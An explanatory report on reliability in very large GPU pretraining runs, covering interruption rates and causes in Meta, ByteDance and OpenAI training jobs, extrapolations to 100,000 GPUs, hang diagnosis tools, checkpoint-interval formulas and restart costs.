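# Engineering failures and reliability in 100,000-GPU pretraining runs, 2024–2025

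## Synchronous training and the public record of very large runs

Pretraining is the first stage of making a large language model. A program runs trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through the model, compares its prediction of each next token with the real text, and adjusts the model's numerical weights to improve its predictions. The arithmetic runs on GPUs, chips that carry out many multiplications in parallel. The job is too large for a single GPU, so developers join thousands of them into a cluster. Each server in Meta's clusters holds eight GPUs.

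Training clusters grew quickly. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, its flagship model of July 2024, on up to 16,384 GPUs (Llama Team, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). By October 2025, xAI had set up a cluster of 100,000 GPUs (Wan, Liu et al., *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, 2025), and Meta's engineers had written communication software for jobs above that size (Si, Balaji et al., *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs*, 2025).

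Developers pay for more GPUs hoping to train a better model. They usually measure improvement by test loss, the model's average prediction error on text kept out of training. When a much larger run improves the model less than people hoped, there are two broad explanations. One is engineering friction, meaning that faults, bugs and coordination used up computing or calendar time, or reduced model quality. The other is diminishing returns, meaning that each further addition of computing improves the model less, even when everything works. Telling the two apart requires knowing how a large run works and how much its developers have disclosed about it.

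### One training step

In each training step, the GPUs process a batch of data, combine their results and update the model. Llama 3's published settings make a good worked example.

The model has to be cut up first. At two bytes per weight, 405 billion weights take about 810 gigabytes, and each of Meta's GPUs had 80. The Llama team therefore cut the model in two directions. Tensor parallelism divides the weight matrices inside each layer among the eight GPUs of a server, where the connections are fastest. Pipeline parallelism deals out the 126 layers to 16 successive groups of GPUs, so that text passes from one group to the next as on an assembly line. Eight times 16 is 128, so 128 GPUs together run text through the whole model. Such a group, with a full copy of the model and its own share of the data, is a replica. (Late in training, when the team moved to passages of 131,072 tokens, it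 cut the passages up as well.)

With 16,384 GPUs there were 128 replicas, and each processed 16 passages of 8,192 tokens per step, for a total of about 16 million tokens across all replicas. Each replica ran its passages forward through the layers to get predictions and an error, then worked backward through the same layers to compute the gradient. The gradient has one number per weight, which gives how quickly the error would rise or fall as that weight increased.

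Since each replica has seen different text, each has a different gradient, and the replicas now have to pool them. They do it in a collective operation, a data exchange in which a whole group of GPUs takes part. Nvidia's standard software for these exchanges is NCCL, and Meta runs its own modified version. In the simplest form of training, with R replicas, the update is

new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_R) / R

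where g₁ to g_R are the gradients and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the move. AdamW, the method that the Llama team used, also scales each move by running averages of past gradients. These averages are part of the optimizer state, and they are bulky: Wan and colleagues put the memory that Adam optimizers take at six times that of the weights. After the update every replica has the same weights again, and the next step begins. At the largest scale that Meta has described, an ordinary step takes about 20 seconds, according to Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*.

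### Why one GPU holds up all the others

The method is synchronous because the sum in that formula needs every term, so all GPUs must finish each step together. If GPU i takes time tᵢ, the step takes the maximum of all the tᵢ, not their average. Adding GPUs makes it more likely that at least one will be slow and delay the step.

*Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes a production pretraining run at OpenAI on 50,000 GPUs in which one optical transceiver on a network switch glitched. It cut the links to four machines, three of them in the job, on and off for about a minute. Engineers call such a brief drop and return a link flap. The whole job's throughput fell by roughly 25% over that minute. This was a good outcome, on a network that OpenAI and its partners had designed to survive such events. OpenAI's companion piece, *Supercomputer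 networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026), calls synchronous jobs a "failure amplifier". The Llama team found that when all its GPUs paused together, for a checkpoint or at the end of a collective operation, the data center's power demand could swing by tens of megawatts.

A GPU that stops altogether is worse than a slow one. The collective operation cannot complete, and the job may simply hang. Wan and colleagues note that with NCCL's time limits a hung job can produce no log output for 30 or 60 minutes. It may seem that the other GPUs could leave the missing gradient out of the sum and carry on with slightly less data. Two things stand in the way. Collective software typically fixes its list of members at the start, as Salpekar and colleagues explain, so a change of membership means that every GPU has to set up its connections again. The other obstacle is memory. To save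 space, Meta's standard scheme spreads the model and its optimizer state over the GPUs with no spare copy, and Si and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to go on with fewer workers. A failed GPU takes with it a piece of the training state that no other GPU has. (So the replicas of the Llama 3 example were less independent than the word suggests. Each could compute with the full set of weights during a step, but none had the whole optimizer state to itself.)

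A stopped job resumes from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and optimizer together with a record of how far the job had got through the data. During Llama 3's training, each GPU wrote between 1 megabyte and 4 gigabytes per checkpoint. The GPUs all wrote at once, which briefly saturated a storage system of 7,500 servers. According to Wan and colleagues, recovering from a failure usually means finding replacement machines, rebuilding the software environment, loading the last checkpoint from remote storage and then recomputing whatever the job had done since.

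Saving checkpoints more often reduces the work lost in a restart but can interrupt the computation more. In the system of Salpekar and colleagues, the GPUs write a checkpoint to permanent storage every 100 steps. At 20 seconds a step, that is one every 33 minutes, so a full restart just before the next save would lose about half an hour of work on every GPU in the job. ByteDance's engineers managed to save after every step with an overhead below 0.9%. They did this by spreading backup copies over other machines in the job, so that a restart need not fetch them from remote storage.

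An interruption is any event, planned or unplanned, that stops the job, and the mean time between interruptions is the average running time from one to the next. Llama 3's training run had 466 interruptions in 54 days, or one every 2.8 hours on average. Some faults, such as silent data corruption, don't stop the job. A chip produces a wrong number without reporting an error, and the collective operation then mixes that number into every chip's update.

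### Effective training time and hardware utilization

Effective training time is the share of elapsed time in which the job makes progress that it keeps:

effective training time = productive time / elapsed time

The Llama team reported an effective training time ratio above 90%. ByteDance's engineers call the same ratio ETTR, and Si and colleagues call it goodput.

Utilization describes how fast the GPUs work while the job is running. The common measure, model FLOPs utilization, divides the rate of arithmetic that the model itself requires by the GPU's theoretical peak. On 16,384 GPUs, Llama 3 training ran at 400 trillion operations per second per GPU, which the team gives as 41% of peak. The same run made progress more than 90% of the time, so its overall output was a little under 40% of the theoretical maximum.

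So most of the gap between peak and actual output had nothing to do with failures. GPUs wait for data from memory and from each other, and some sit idle while the pipeline fills and drains. The Llama team gives the ratio of that pipeline idle time as (P − 1) / (V × M), where P is the number of pipeline groups, V the number of separate blocks of layers in each group, and M the number of small portions into which each replica divides its data. Utilization was 43% on 8,192 GPUs. When the team doubled the number of replicas and kept the total batch the same, each replica had half as much data and utilization fell to 41%. The team attributes the drop to the smaller batch per replica, and the formula probably explains part of it, because M shrank.

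The two measures can also move in opposite directions, so a developer who reports only one percentage leaves out much of the lost training capacity. A slow GPU lowers utilization without reducing effective training time, because the job never stops. A deliberate restart to install faster code reduces effective training time but then raises utilization. Wan and colleagues show a ten-day stretch of a 1,000-GPU job that consisted of 28 separate runs. Some of the restarts followed faults and others were the engineers' choice, and utilization rose as the engineers made improvements.

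### What developers have published

Most of what outsiders know about runs of this size comes from six accounts, all by the companies that did the training. One is a video, *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, in which OpenAI staff look back on training that model. Deciphr AI's machine-generated notes on the video, also titled *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, include quotations from it.

| Account | Date | GPUs | What the developers disclose |
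|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta) | July 2024 | 16,384 | Interruptions over 54 days, by cause; effective training time; utilization |
| OpenAI's video on GPT-4.5, as quoted by Deciphr AI | April 2025 | Not given | Recollections of planning, early failures and one rare software bug; almost no figures |
| Wan and colleagues (ByteDance) | October 2025 | 9,600 | 97% effective training time over three months; incidents across 778,135 jobs of all kinds |
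| Si and colleagues (Meta) | October 2025 | Up to 96,000 in start-up tests | Communication software for Llama 4; time needed to start a job |
| Salpekar and colleagues (Meta) | Early 2026 | 32,000 and 98,000 | Interruptions by cause in the smaller job; recovery times in a test at the larger size |
| Araujo and colleagues (OpenAI, Microsoft and chip makers) | May 2026 | 50,000 and 75,000 | Network faults during production runs and their effect on speed |

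No row in the table combines a finished model, about 100,000 GPUs and a full log of what went wrong. Llama 3 comes closest to a full log, but it was trained on about a sixth as many GPUs, and that log covers only 54 days of training.

Meta's figures for 98,000 GPUs come from a single short experiment. Salpekar and colleagues divided the machines, in four buildings, into 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs, deliberately took one down, and recorded how long the others stalled and how the lost one recovered. They report that they could run the test only once, that two faults in their own software had lengthened the stall, and that they were still waiting for 100,000 free GPUs to repeat it. They used 256 GPUs and much smaller models to test whether their method harms the resulting model, and they concede that extrapolating from those tests to full size is questionable. The same paper's data on 32,000 GPUs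 are more reliable, since they come from a recurring training job.

ByteDance's tally lists about 55,000 incidents for 778,135 jobs, or one for every 14 jobs. Most of those jobs must have been small or short, because a run of months on thousands of GPUs has many incidents. The tally is therefore a fair guide to what breaks, but not to how often a very large run stops. Si and colleagues found that standard NCCL takes over four minutes to initialize at 96,000 GPUs, a time their version cut by up to a factor of 11, but they published no record of failures in Llama 4's training.

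Four of the six accounts are engineering papers in which researchers present a remedy and choose which problems to describe and which baseline to beat. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but problems for which nobody had a publishable fix are probably underrepresented.

OpenAI has disclosed least about the details of most interest, including how many GPUs trained GPT-4.5. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), its February launch statement, says the company trained the model on "Microsoft Azure AI supercomputers" but gives no number of GPUs. The quotations from the video do not give one for GPT-4.5 either. Deciphr AI's notes list multi-cluster training, the training of one model on GPUs in more than one cluster at once, among the changes GPT-4.5 required, but this does not establish the size of the run. The one large figure in the notes, 10 million GPUs, comes from a question about a future run.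 The network paper by Araujo and colleagues gives 50,000 and 75,000 GPUs for two jobs without naming the models. It reports only network faults and does not count failed GPUs or restarts. It is therefore unknown where GPT-4.5 falls on the scale from Llama 3's 16,384 GPUs to 100,000 or more, or how many times its training stopped.

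## Interruptions: how often training stops and what breaks

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists 466 interruptions over 54 days of Meta's Llama 3 405B training run and gives a cause for nearly every one. Of these, 47 were planned, for firmware upgrades or changes to the configuration or dataset. The other 419 were unexpected, one every 3.1 hours on average. Automation handled almost all of them, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times.

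The Llama team's breakdown of the 419 unexpected interruptions contains a misprint. It lists 148 under faulty GPUs and gives their share as 30.1%, but 148 of 419 is 35.3%. The error is in the percentage, because the counts add up to 419 while the printed percentages add up to only about 95%. The error also affects the text, which attributes 58.7% of unexpected interruptions to GPU problems of all kinds. By the counts, the share is 268 of 419, or 64%.

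### What broke on 16,384 GPUs and on 32,000

Salpekar and colleagues give a similar breakdown for Meta's later recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. It had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, which for about 4,000 servers is nine a day, or one every 2.6 hours. Although the job used twice as many GPUs as Llama 3's, it stopped only a little more often. Llama 3's unexpected interruptions work out at 3.8 per 1,000 servers per day, so the later job's rate per server was almost 40% lower.

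The rates in this table are calculated from the published counts and are again per 1,000 servers per day. A dash means Meta's breakdown for that job does not include that row.

| Cause | Llama 3: count (share) | Llama 3: rate | 32,000-GPU job: count (share) | 32,000-GPU job: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 (35.3%) | 1.34 | 50 (7.4%) | 0.17 |
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 72 (17.2%) | 0.65 | 155 (22.9%) | 0.53 |
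| Software bug | 54 (12.9%) | 0.49 | 48 (7.1%) | 0.16 |
| Network switch or cable | 35 (8.4%) | 0.32 | 36 (5.3%) | 0.12 |
| Unplanned host maintenance | 32 (7.6%) | 0.29 | 42 (6.2%) | 0.14 |
| GPU SRAM | 19 (4.5%) | 0.17 | 8 (1.2%) | 0.03 |
| GPU system processor | 17 (4.1%) | 0.15 | – | – |
| NCCL watchdog timeout | 7 (1.7%) | 0.06 | 61 (9.0%) | 0.21 |
| Network card | 7 (1.7%) | 0.06 | – | – |
| Silent data corruption (later row includes other numerical errors) | 6 (1.4%) | 0.05 | 37 (5.5%) | 0.13 |
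| GPU thermal interface and sensor | 6 (1.4%) | 0.05 | 1 (0.2%) | under 0.01 |
| SSD | 3 (0.7%) | 0.03 | 30 (4.4%) | 0.10 |
| PCIe device | – | – | 122 (18.0%) | 0.41 |
| Kernel fault | – | – | 39 (5.8%) | 0.13 |
| System reboot | – | – | 38 (5.6%) | 0.13 |
| Everything else | 13 (3.1%) | 0.12 | 11 (1.6%) | 0.04 |
| Total | 419 | 3.79 | 678 | 2.30 |

"Faulty GPU" (in the later table "faulty GPU compute") appears to mean trouble in the processor itself, and neither paper divides it further. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, sits in stacks beside the processor and holds the weights and other data the computation needs. Error-correcting circuits repair a single flipped bit automatically. When two bits flip together, the circuits can detect the error but not correct it. According to *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia's A100 and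 H100 GPUs then replace the faulty row of memory with a spare one and terminate any process that was using the bad address, so that the wrong value doesn't spread. In a synchronous job, terminating one process stops the whole job. According to *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from such faults in place, the GPU can sometimes run a replacement process without a reset.

The other GPU rows account for fewer interruptions. SRAM is the fast memory on the processor chip. The GPU system processor is a coprocessor that takes over some of the driver's work from the server's CPU. The thermal interface carries heat away from the chip.

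PCIe is the connection inside a server that links the CPU to the GPUs, network cards and SSDs. Kernel faults are Linux crashes and lockups, which a reboot usually fixed. An NCCL watchdog timeout means that a collective operation ran past its time limit. Nobody has established why, so the Llama team classifies these cases as "unknown".

The per-server rate of interruptions from faulty GPUs fell by about seven-eighths between the two jobs, the largest change of any cause. Salpekar and colleagues attribute the drop to earlier work on specific failure modes and the aggressive removal of malfunctioning GPUs. Memory faults became the most common cause even though their rate fell by about a fifth, because other causes fell faster.

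PCIe problems, by contrast, were new. Meta's engineers traced some of them to a firmware bug that locked SSDs into read-only mode. Others involved GPUs that reported uncorrectable errors or parity mismatches, so relabeling could account for part of the fall in "faulty GPU" interruptions. The two categories overlap in Meta's research clusters. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) analyzes 11 months of data from two clusters with 24,000 A100 GPUs between them. In the larger one, 43% of PCIe errors coincided with a GPU "falling off the bus", meaning the server had lost contact with it. But relabeling can't explain the whole decline, because even if all 122 PCIe interruptions had been faulty GPUs, the combined rate would be 0.58, less than half of Llama 3's 1.34.

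Other operators' rankings only partly agree. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reproduces a ByteDance fault table for clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs, in which memory errors rank first at 38.9%. But Cui and colleagues found that memory errors were relatively rare in two and a half years of data from Delta, a University of Illinois system with 1,168 GPUs. The average time between memory errors there was over 30 times as long as between other GPU hardware errors, and the GPU system processor was the least reliable part.

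Differences in hardware and workload may explain much of this. Most of Delta's GPUs were older models than the H100, and they were busy only about half the time, whereas a pretraining job keeps its GPUs busy for weeks. *Leto* cites field data in which H100s with 96 gigabytes of memory had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as A100s with 40, more than the 2.4 times that memory size alone would predict. Kokolis and colleagues traced a wave of system processor timeouts to a software regression, which a driver patch fixed.

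Rankings like these quickly go out of date. Over about a year, the failure rate in Meta's larger research cluster ranged from 2.5 to 17.5 per 1,000 servers per day, as one problem replaced another. Some of the apparent increases came from new health checks that detected faults nobody had been counting.

### Why more servers mean shorter runs

Suppose that each server fails at a constant average rate of λ per day. The probability that one server gets through t days without failing is then e^(−λt). The job keeps going only if all N servers do, and if they fail independently, their probabilities multiply:

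P(no failure in t days) = (e^(−λt))^N = e^(−Nλt)

This is the formula for a single machine with a failure rate of Nλ, so

mean time between interruptions = 1 / (Nλ)

Doubling the number of servers halves the average time between interruptions. For Llama 3, λ, the interruption rate per server, was about 0.0038 per day. At that rate, a job on one server would be interrupted every 264 days on average, while a job on 2,048 servers would be interrupted every 3.1 hours.

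Kokolis and colleagues tested the rule on their 4 million jobs. Jobs on 8 GPUs averaged 47.7 days between failures and jobs on 1,024 GPUs averaged 7.9 hours, a 145-fold difference where the rule predicts 128-fold. The fit was close from 32 GPUs to about 4,000, the largest size for which they had good data, so figures for larger jobs are projections.

The assumption that machines fail independently is only roughly true. Wan and colleagues use it to decide how many spare machines ByteDance keeps ready, because they find that failures typically hit one machine at a time. But a defective machine that stays in service fails repeatedly. One 1,024-GPU job on Meta's research clusters failed and was requeued 35 times. Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 numerical faults in their table to seven servers. Shared equipment can also make servers fail together, but if a switch takes down 32 servers at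 once, the job stops only once.

Such clustering of failures makes the intervals between them uneven. It probably distorts the average less, because a system with twice as many GPUs should have about twice as many bad servers and switches. For extrapolation, the weaker assumption is that λ stays the same as the system grows. A system of 100,000 GPUs needs more layers of network, its software has to work at a scale nobody has tried before, and many of its parts may be new.

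### Extrapolating to 100,000 GPUs

A cluster of 100,000 GPUs has 12,500 servers. Applying the formula to Meta's various measured rates gives quite different answers:

| Source of the rate | Interruptions per 1,000 servers per day | Per day on 12,500 servers | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000-GPU job | 2.3 | 29 | 50 minutes |
| Smaller research cluster | 2.3 | 29 | 49 minutes |
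| Llama 3, unexpected only | 3.8 | 47 | 30 minutes |
| Larger research cluster | 6.5 | 81 | 18 minutes |
| Meta's own figure for 100,000 GPUs | 6.4 (implied) | 80 | 18 minutes |

Meta's own figure, from Salpekar and colleagues, is one failure every 18 minutes for a job on 100,000 GPUs. This implies that each server fails almost three times as often as in the 32,000-GPU job in the same paper, a difference they don't explain. They attribute the figure to "estimates from our studies" in the introduction and to "our production data" in a later section, but give no failure count or observation period. Their full-size test was too short to supply an average, but Meta may have other logs, because Si and colleagues mention production runs on up to 100,000 GPUs.

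The reasons given here are inferred. New hardware is one possible reason. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of much smaller models, reports that training on a brand-new cluster made faulty GPUs more likely. Meta's cluster also seems to have been new, since Salpekar and colleagues tested their software on CPUs before the GPUs were available. The recurring 32,000-GPU job, by contrast, benefited from long efforts to remove bad machines. If new hardware is the explanation, the 18 minutes would lengthen as the cluster aged.

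The larger network could also explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. In the 32,000-GPU job, switches and cables caused 0.12 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or about 1.5 a day on 12,500 servers. To raise the total from 29 to 80 on their own, they would have to cause more than 50 a day, about 35 times as many. Larger clusters can also fail in new ways. Si and colleagues found that beyond about 64,000 GPUs, the queue for incoming connections overflowed and connections dropped without any error message. They found this bug by emulating a large cluster on CPUs and fixed it, but similar bugs may have appeared only in real runs.

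The number may also be a cautious estimate from older data. At the larger research cluster's rate of 6.5, a job on 98,304 GPUs, the size of Meta's test, would fail every 18.0 minutes. Neither paper connects the two figures, and the match may be a coincidence. If Meta used that rate, the estimate was probably too pessimistic, because Kokolis and colleagues projected one failure every 1.8 hours for 16,384 GPUs, while Llama 3's training on that many GPUs averaged 3.1 hours between unexpected stops.

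ByteDance's large jobs also suggest longer intervals between interruptions. Wan and colleagues list the incidents in two jobs on 9,600 GPUs. One had 155 incidents in three months, excluding deliberate restarts, and the other had 94 in one month. If the lists are complete, the rates are about 1.4 and 2.6 incidents per 1,000 servers per day, which would mean a stop every 80 or 44 minutes on 100,000 GPUs.

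For a cluster that engineers have had time to clean up, an interval of 30 to 50 minutes between interruptions is better supported than 18 minutes. But 18 minutes is still plausible, since one of the two research clusters had nearly three times the failure rate of the other despite having the same design, perhaps because its jobs worked the GPUs harder. The choice of interval substantially changes the estimate of how much computing a 100,000-GPU job loses, because the time lost to each stop is a larger share of a shorter interval.

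### Crashes, hangs and deliberate restarts

Meta's tables classify interruptions by the part that broke. Engineers on duty first see a symptom, and ByteDance's three-month table of 778,135 jobs classifies incidents that way:

| Type of incident | Count | Share | Main symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit failure | 39,687 | 71.7% | CUDA error (36.1%), CPU overload (11.0%), CPU out of memory (10.1%), full disk (5.0%) |
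| Implicit failure | 6,096 | 11.0% | Job hang (9.9%), drop in utilization (0.8%), invalid numerical value (0.3%) |
| Manual restart | 9,582 | 17.3% | Change of code or data |

An explicit failure leaves an error message or exit code that engineers can use to locate the problem. The most common message comes from CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on GPUs. Wan and colleagues usually detect an explicit failure within about a minute and find the faulty machine in another 2 to 15 minutes.

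GPU memory errors make up 0.3% of ByteDance's table, against 22.9% of Meta's. The gap doesn't necessarily mean the hardware is very different. A memory fault may well appear to the program as a CUDA error, and ByteDance's table also includes many small jobs that fail for mundane reasons such as a full disk.

In an implicit failure, the job hangs, slows down or produces nonsense without identifying a source. Engineers at ByteDance spent more than an hour and a half diagnosing one hang by hand. The same symptom can have different causes. In one month of jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, Wan and colleagues traced 21 of 26 hangs to infrastructure and five to users' code, but they traced 41 of 62 illegal memory accesses to code. Kokolis and colleagues point out that timeouts are especially misleading. When a collective operation fails to finish, the message comes from a GPU that was waiting. That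 GPU may be working properly, while the one that caused the timeout is stuck loading its next batch of data and reports nothing.

In the remaining 17.3% of incidents, engineers stopped a working job to change it, usually to install faster code or adjust the data. In ByteDance's two big jobs, these restarts made up 20 of 175 incidents in the three-month job and 31 of 125 in the one-month job. The one-month job trained a mixture-of-experts model, in which only some parts of the network process each token, and it needed more custom code. By the end of training, utilization was 1.25 times its initial level in the three-month job and 1.58 times in the one-month job. Llama 3's 47 planned stops were 10% of its interruptions.

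Engineers stop some runs deliberately to install updates, so counting every stop as a breakdown overstates hardware trouble. If a job fails just after an update, they can't immediately tell whether the new code or a machine caused the failure. ByteDance reduces deliberate stops by holding non-urgent changes until the next failure, for up to 24 hours by default, and installing them during that restart.

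The remedies that worked are further evidence of the causes. Across 19 ByteDance jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs, 32.5% of failures were resolved by removing a machine that live checks had flagged. Another 22.7% were resolved by restarting without replacing anything, which suggests that those faults were transient, such as a brief loss of a network link. A further 9.2% were resolved when engineers reverted to an earlier version of the code.

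### Finding the faulty machine in a hung job

When a training job on 32,000 GPUs hangs, thousands of healthy machines wait, directly or indirectly, for a faulty one. Si and colleagues write that before Meta automated the search, its production engineers could spend hours or even days looking for that machine, and further failures might occur in the meantime.

An error log can point to a healthy GPU when a different one has failed. For example, GPUs A and B might share a server and exchange partial results for each layer, while B also pools its gradient with C, a GPU in another replica. If A freezes just before an exchange with B, B waits for A. C finishes its own layers, enters the gradient exchange and waits for B. C eventually times out and logs a failed exchange with B, even though B and the network between B and C are healthy.

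Si and colleagues found that NCCL's built-in diagnostic system didn't adequately distinguish an original failure from the failures it caused. It also didn't record whether each GPU had started a given operation, so they added that record to Meta's version of the library. In their analysis, they assume that the job has hung long enough for every operation that could finish to have finished. They also assume that if an operation hasn't started on a GPU, it is waiting, directly or indirectly, for the operation now running there.

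With these records, the tool of Salpekar and colleagues builds a wait-for graph, a diagram in which an arrow leads from each stalled item to whatever it is waiting for. It does so in two stages:

1. The items in the first graph are collective operations. On B, the layer exchange with A is running and the gradient exchange with C is pending, so an arrow leads from the gradient exchange to the layer exchange. The layer exchange has no outgoing arrow. It is a leaf of the graph, and the blockage starts there.
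2. The items in the second graph are the GPUs taking part in that one operation. The records show which GPUs never joined and which joined but made no progress. B joined and is waiting for A, which never did. A is therefore the leaf, and engineers should look at A's server.

The tool collects records from all GPUs every 5 to 20 seconds and analyzes them in under 5 seconds, even for a job on 32,000 GPUs. For slow jobs, it instead adds up the time each GPU spends in collective operations. A slow GPU arrives last and hardly waits, so its total is unusually low.

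Si and colleagues describe two uses of their own version of the tool. In the first, a job on 8,000 GPUs kept restarting, and the cause was not clear from its error logs. The analysis identified the first gradient exchange that failed, then the server that first stopped sending data, which had a faulty network card. In the second, a developer had only a generic timeout message. All but one of the GPUs in a tensor-parallel group had entered the group's last operation, and the developer found a bug in the model code that made the remaining GPU hang before reaching it.

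Salpekar and colleagues tested the tool's accuracy by injecting about 1,500 failures into dozens of jobs, which made the jobs hang. The tool named the faulty server in 97.8% of cases. In the other 2.2%, it gave a short list that included the faulty server, usually because the records didn't show whether the sender or the receiver was at fault. This is strong evidence that the tool works on the kinds of hangs the engineers injected. But the test jobs used only hundreds of GPUs each, and real faults can be more unusual than injected ones. Meta also hadn't yet connected the tool to the automatic recovery system that it tested on 98,000 GPUs. That system instead declared a GPU dead after 60 seconds without a signal.

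Tests of such tools outside Meta have also stayed well below 100,000 GPUs. *CCL-D* (2026), which describes a newer system for diagnosing hangs and slowdowns, reports tests on up to 4,000 GPUs.

When a job hangs, Wan and colleagues at ByteDance replace a whole group of suspect machines, because an exact diagnosis would leave thousands of GPUs idle. Their software collects a stack trace from every training process, which lists the functions the process is currently running. Most healthy machines should have identical traces, so the software groups the traces, treats the largest groups as healthy, and looks for the pipeline or other parallel group that the outliers share. It then removes all the machines in that group and restarts the job with spares. In a 9,600-GPU job, this can mean replacing eight machines to remove one or two faulty ones. After one hang, they removed six machines. Several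 days of stress tests, run after the job had restarted, showed that two of the six had defective GPU cores.

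## Effective training time: how much computing a failure costs

After engineers find the faulty machine, they still have to restart the job. Losing ten minutes on 100,000 GPUs wastes about 17,000 GPU-hours.

### From the fault to the first new step

The loss has four parts: detecting the failure, finding a replacement machine, restarting the job, and redoing lost work.

Detection can be slow because a dead GPU and a waiting one look alike to the rest of the job. PyTorch, the software library that Meta and ByteDance use for training, aborts a stalled operation after about 10 minutes by default. Wan and colleagues at ByteDance use software that checks the machines directly every few seconds. It detects a crashed network card within 30 seconds and a missing GPU within 10 seconds.

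Finding a replacement takes longest when the job hands back all its machines and asks the cluster for a new set. In ByteDance's tests, requeuing a job this way took 454 seconds on 2,048 GPUs and 768 seconds on 16,384. A job can instead use warm spares, machines that have already passed their health checks and loaded the training software. ByteDance's engineers keep enough spares to cover 99% of cases, or four for a job on 1,024 machines. These spares cut recovery time by up to a factor of 10.87.

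A restart consists of launching the training program, reconnecting the GPUs and loading the checkpoint. This can be slow even on a small cluster. On 504 GPUs, *From Detection to Recovery* reports averages of 33 minutes of loading per restart and 0.98 hours lost per failure.

A restarted job may also run slowly at first. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a 21.9-day pretraining run on 6,144 GPUs in which the job recovered 103 times. The median time to the first new step was 9.7 minutes, of which 5.5 went to detecting the failure, shutting the job down and rescheduling it, and 4.2 to initializing the training program. The job then needed a median of 34 minutes to reach 90% of its normal utilization, and 50 minutes to reach 95%. Reflection's engineers estimate that a typical restart loses roughly an hour in total. In 19 cases the job crashed again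 before returning to full speed.

This slow climb lowers utilization, not effective training time. Utilization averaged 18% over the run against 21% at full speed.

### How often to save a checkpoint

Kokolis and colleagues give a formula for the effective training time of a long, high-priority job:

effective training time ≈ (1 − (R + T/2) / M) / (1 + S/T)

Here M is the mean time between failures and R is the time from a failure until the job is training again. T is the time between checkpoints, and S is how long each save delays training. A failure is equally likely at any point between two checkpoints, so it destroys T/2 of work on average.

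Engineers can choose T. Saving takes up a share of about S/T of the time, which shrinks as checkpoints become rarer. Redone work takes up a share of about T/(2M), which grows. The sum is smallest when the two shares are equal:

T = √(2 × S × M)

*A first order approximation to the optimum checkpoint interval* (Young, 1974) introduced this rule, and *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (Daly, 2006) refined it with a more complete cost function. At the best interval, saving checkpoints and redoing lost work together take up a fraction √(2S/M) of the time. In Young's version, the restart time R doesn't affect the best interval, because a restart takes the same time however old the last checkpoint is.

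Suppose a save pauses training for 5 seconds and failures come every 18 minutes (1,080 seconds), Meta's figure for 100,000 GPUs. The checkpoint interval is then T = √(2 × 5 × 1,080), or about 104 seconds. Saving takes 4.8% of the time and redoing lost work takes another 4.8%, for a total of nearly 10%. With Llama 3's 2.8 hours between interruptions and the same 5-second save, the interval would be about five minutes and the total about 3%.

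S includes only the time training is paused for a save. According to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024), a full save on large systems runs in the background for several minutes but typically pauses the job for only seconds, so 5 seconds is a realistic figure. However, a background save that takes several minutes can't finish every 104 seconds, and if the job fails before the save is complete, it has to restart from the previous checkpoint. Following the rule at 100,000 GPUs therefore requires either much faster storage or checkpoint copies kept somewhere other than storage.

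ByteDance avoids that bottleneck by keeping backups in the memory of other machines. On 16,384 GPUs, with a model of 256 billion parameters, each save held up training for 0.02 seconds, against 13 seconds for an ordinary save to storage. The rule then gives an interval of under 7 seconds, shorter than one of Meta's 20-second steps, so the job should save after every step. A failure would then destroy half a step on average. Even with a failure every 18 minutes, saving and redone work would together take under 2% of the time if ByteDance's overhead of less than 0.9% held at that scale. R would then be the main loss.

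### Why restarts slow down as jobs grow

Salpekar and colleagues timed each stage of a restart on up to 98,000 GPUs. They lacked the resources to repeat the largest measurements, and they warn that the time some stages take varies a lot between attempts.

Allocating GPUs took up to five minutes when the job returned all of them to Meta's cluster and requested a new set. Keeping a few spares ready removed most of that delay. Setting up the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000. Starting PyTorch, loading the checkpoint and running health checks took about as long on a large job as on a small one. The first training step then took several minutes, instead of the usual 20 seconds, because the program was still compiling code and filling its data queues.

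A restart took up to 10 minutes in total. Connection setup and the first step took nearly seven of those minutes, so the total probably applies only when spares were ready.

Connection setup is the stage that gets clearly worse with size. It took 12 times as long in the job with six times as many GPUs. Si and colleagues, who wrote Meta's communication library NCCLX, found several reasons in standard NCCL. Every GPU has to register with a single server, and at 100,000 GPUs the last one waits 100 seconds to connect. The GPUs then pass control data around a ring that includes all of them, so the number of hops grows with the size of the job. Each GPU's host also works out the layout of the network, which takes work that grows with the square of the number of GPUs and took 10 seconds at 48,000 GPUs.

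The NCCLX engineers addressed each of these problems. They replaced the single server with a faster lookup service, which cut the time to form the ring at 16,000 GPUs from 18.45 to 4.1 seconds. They sent control data around the ring in both directions at once, which halved the number of hops, and reduced the number of these exchanges from seven to four. They also rewrote the slowest calculations so that their running time grows only in proportion to the number of GPUs.

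The 11-fold speedup at 96,000 GPUs doesn't make a restart 11 times as fast. Standard NCCL needed a little over four minutes, so an 11-fold speedup would cut that to about 22 seconds, but Salpekar and colleagues measured 200 seconds with Meta's customized library. The two figures probably cover different work. Si and colleagues timed the creation of the default process group, the communication group that includes every GPU, while the 200 seconds covers starting all the connections in a training job, which has about 10 kinds of groups.

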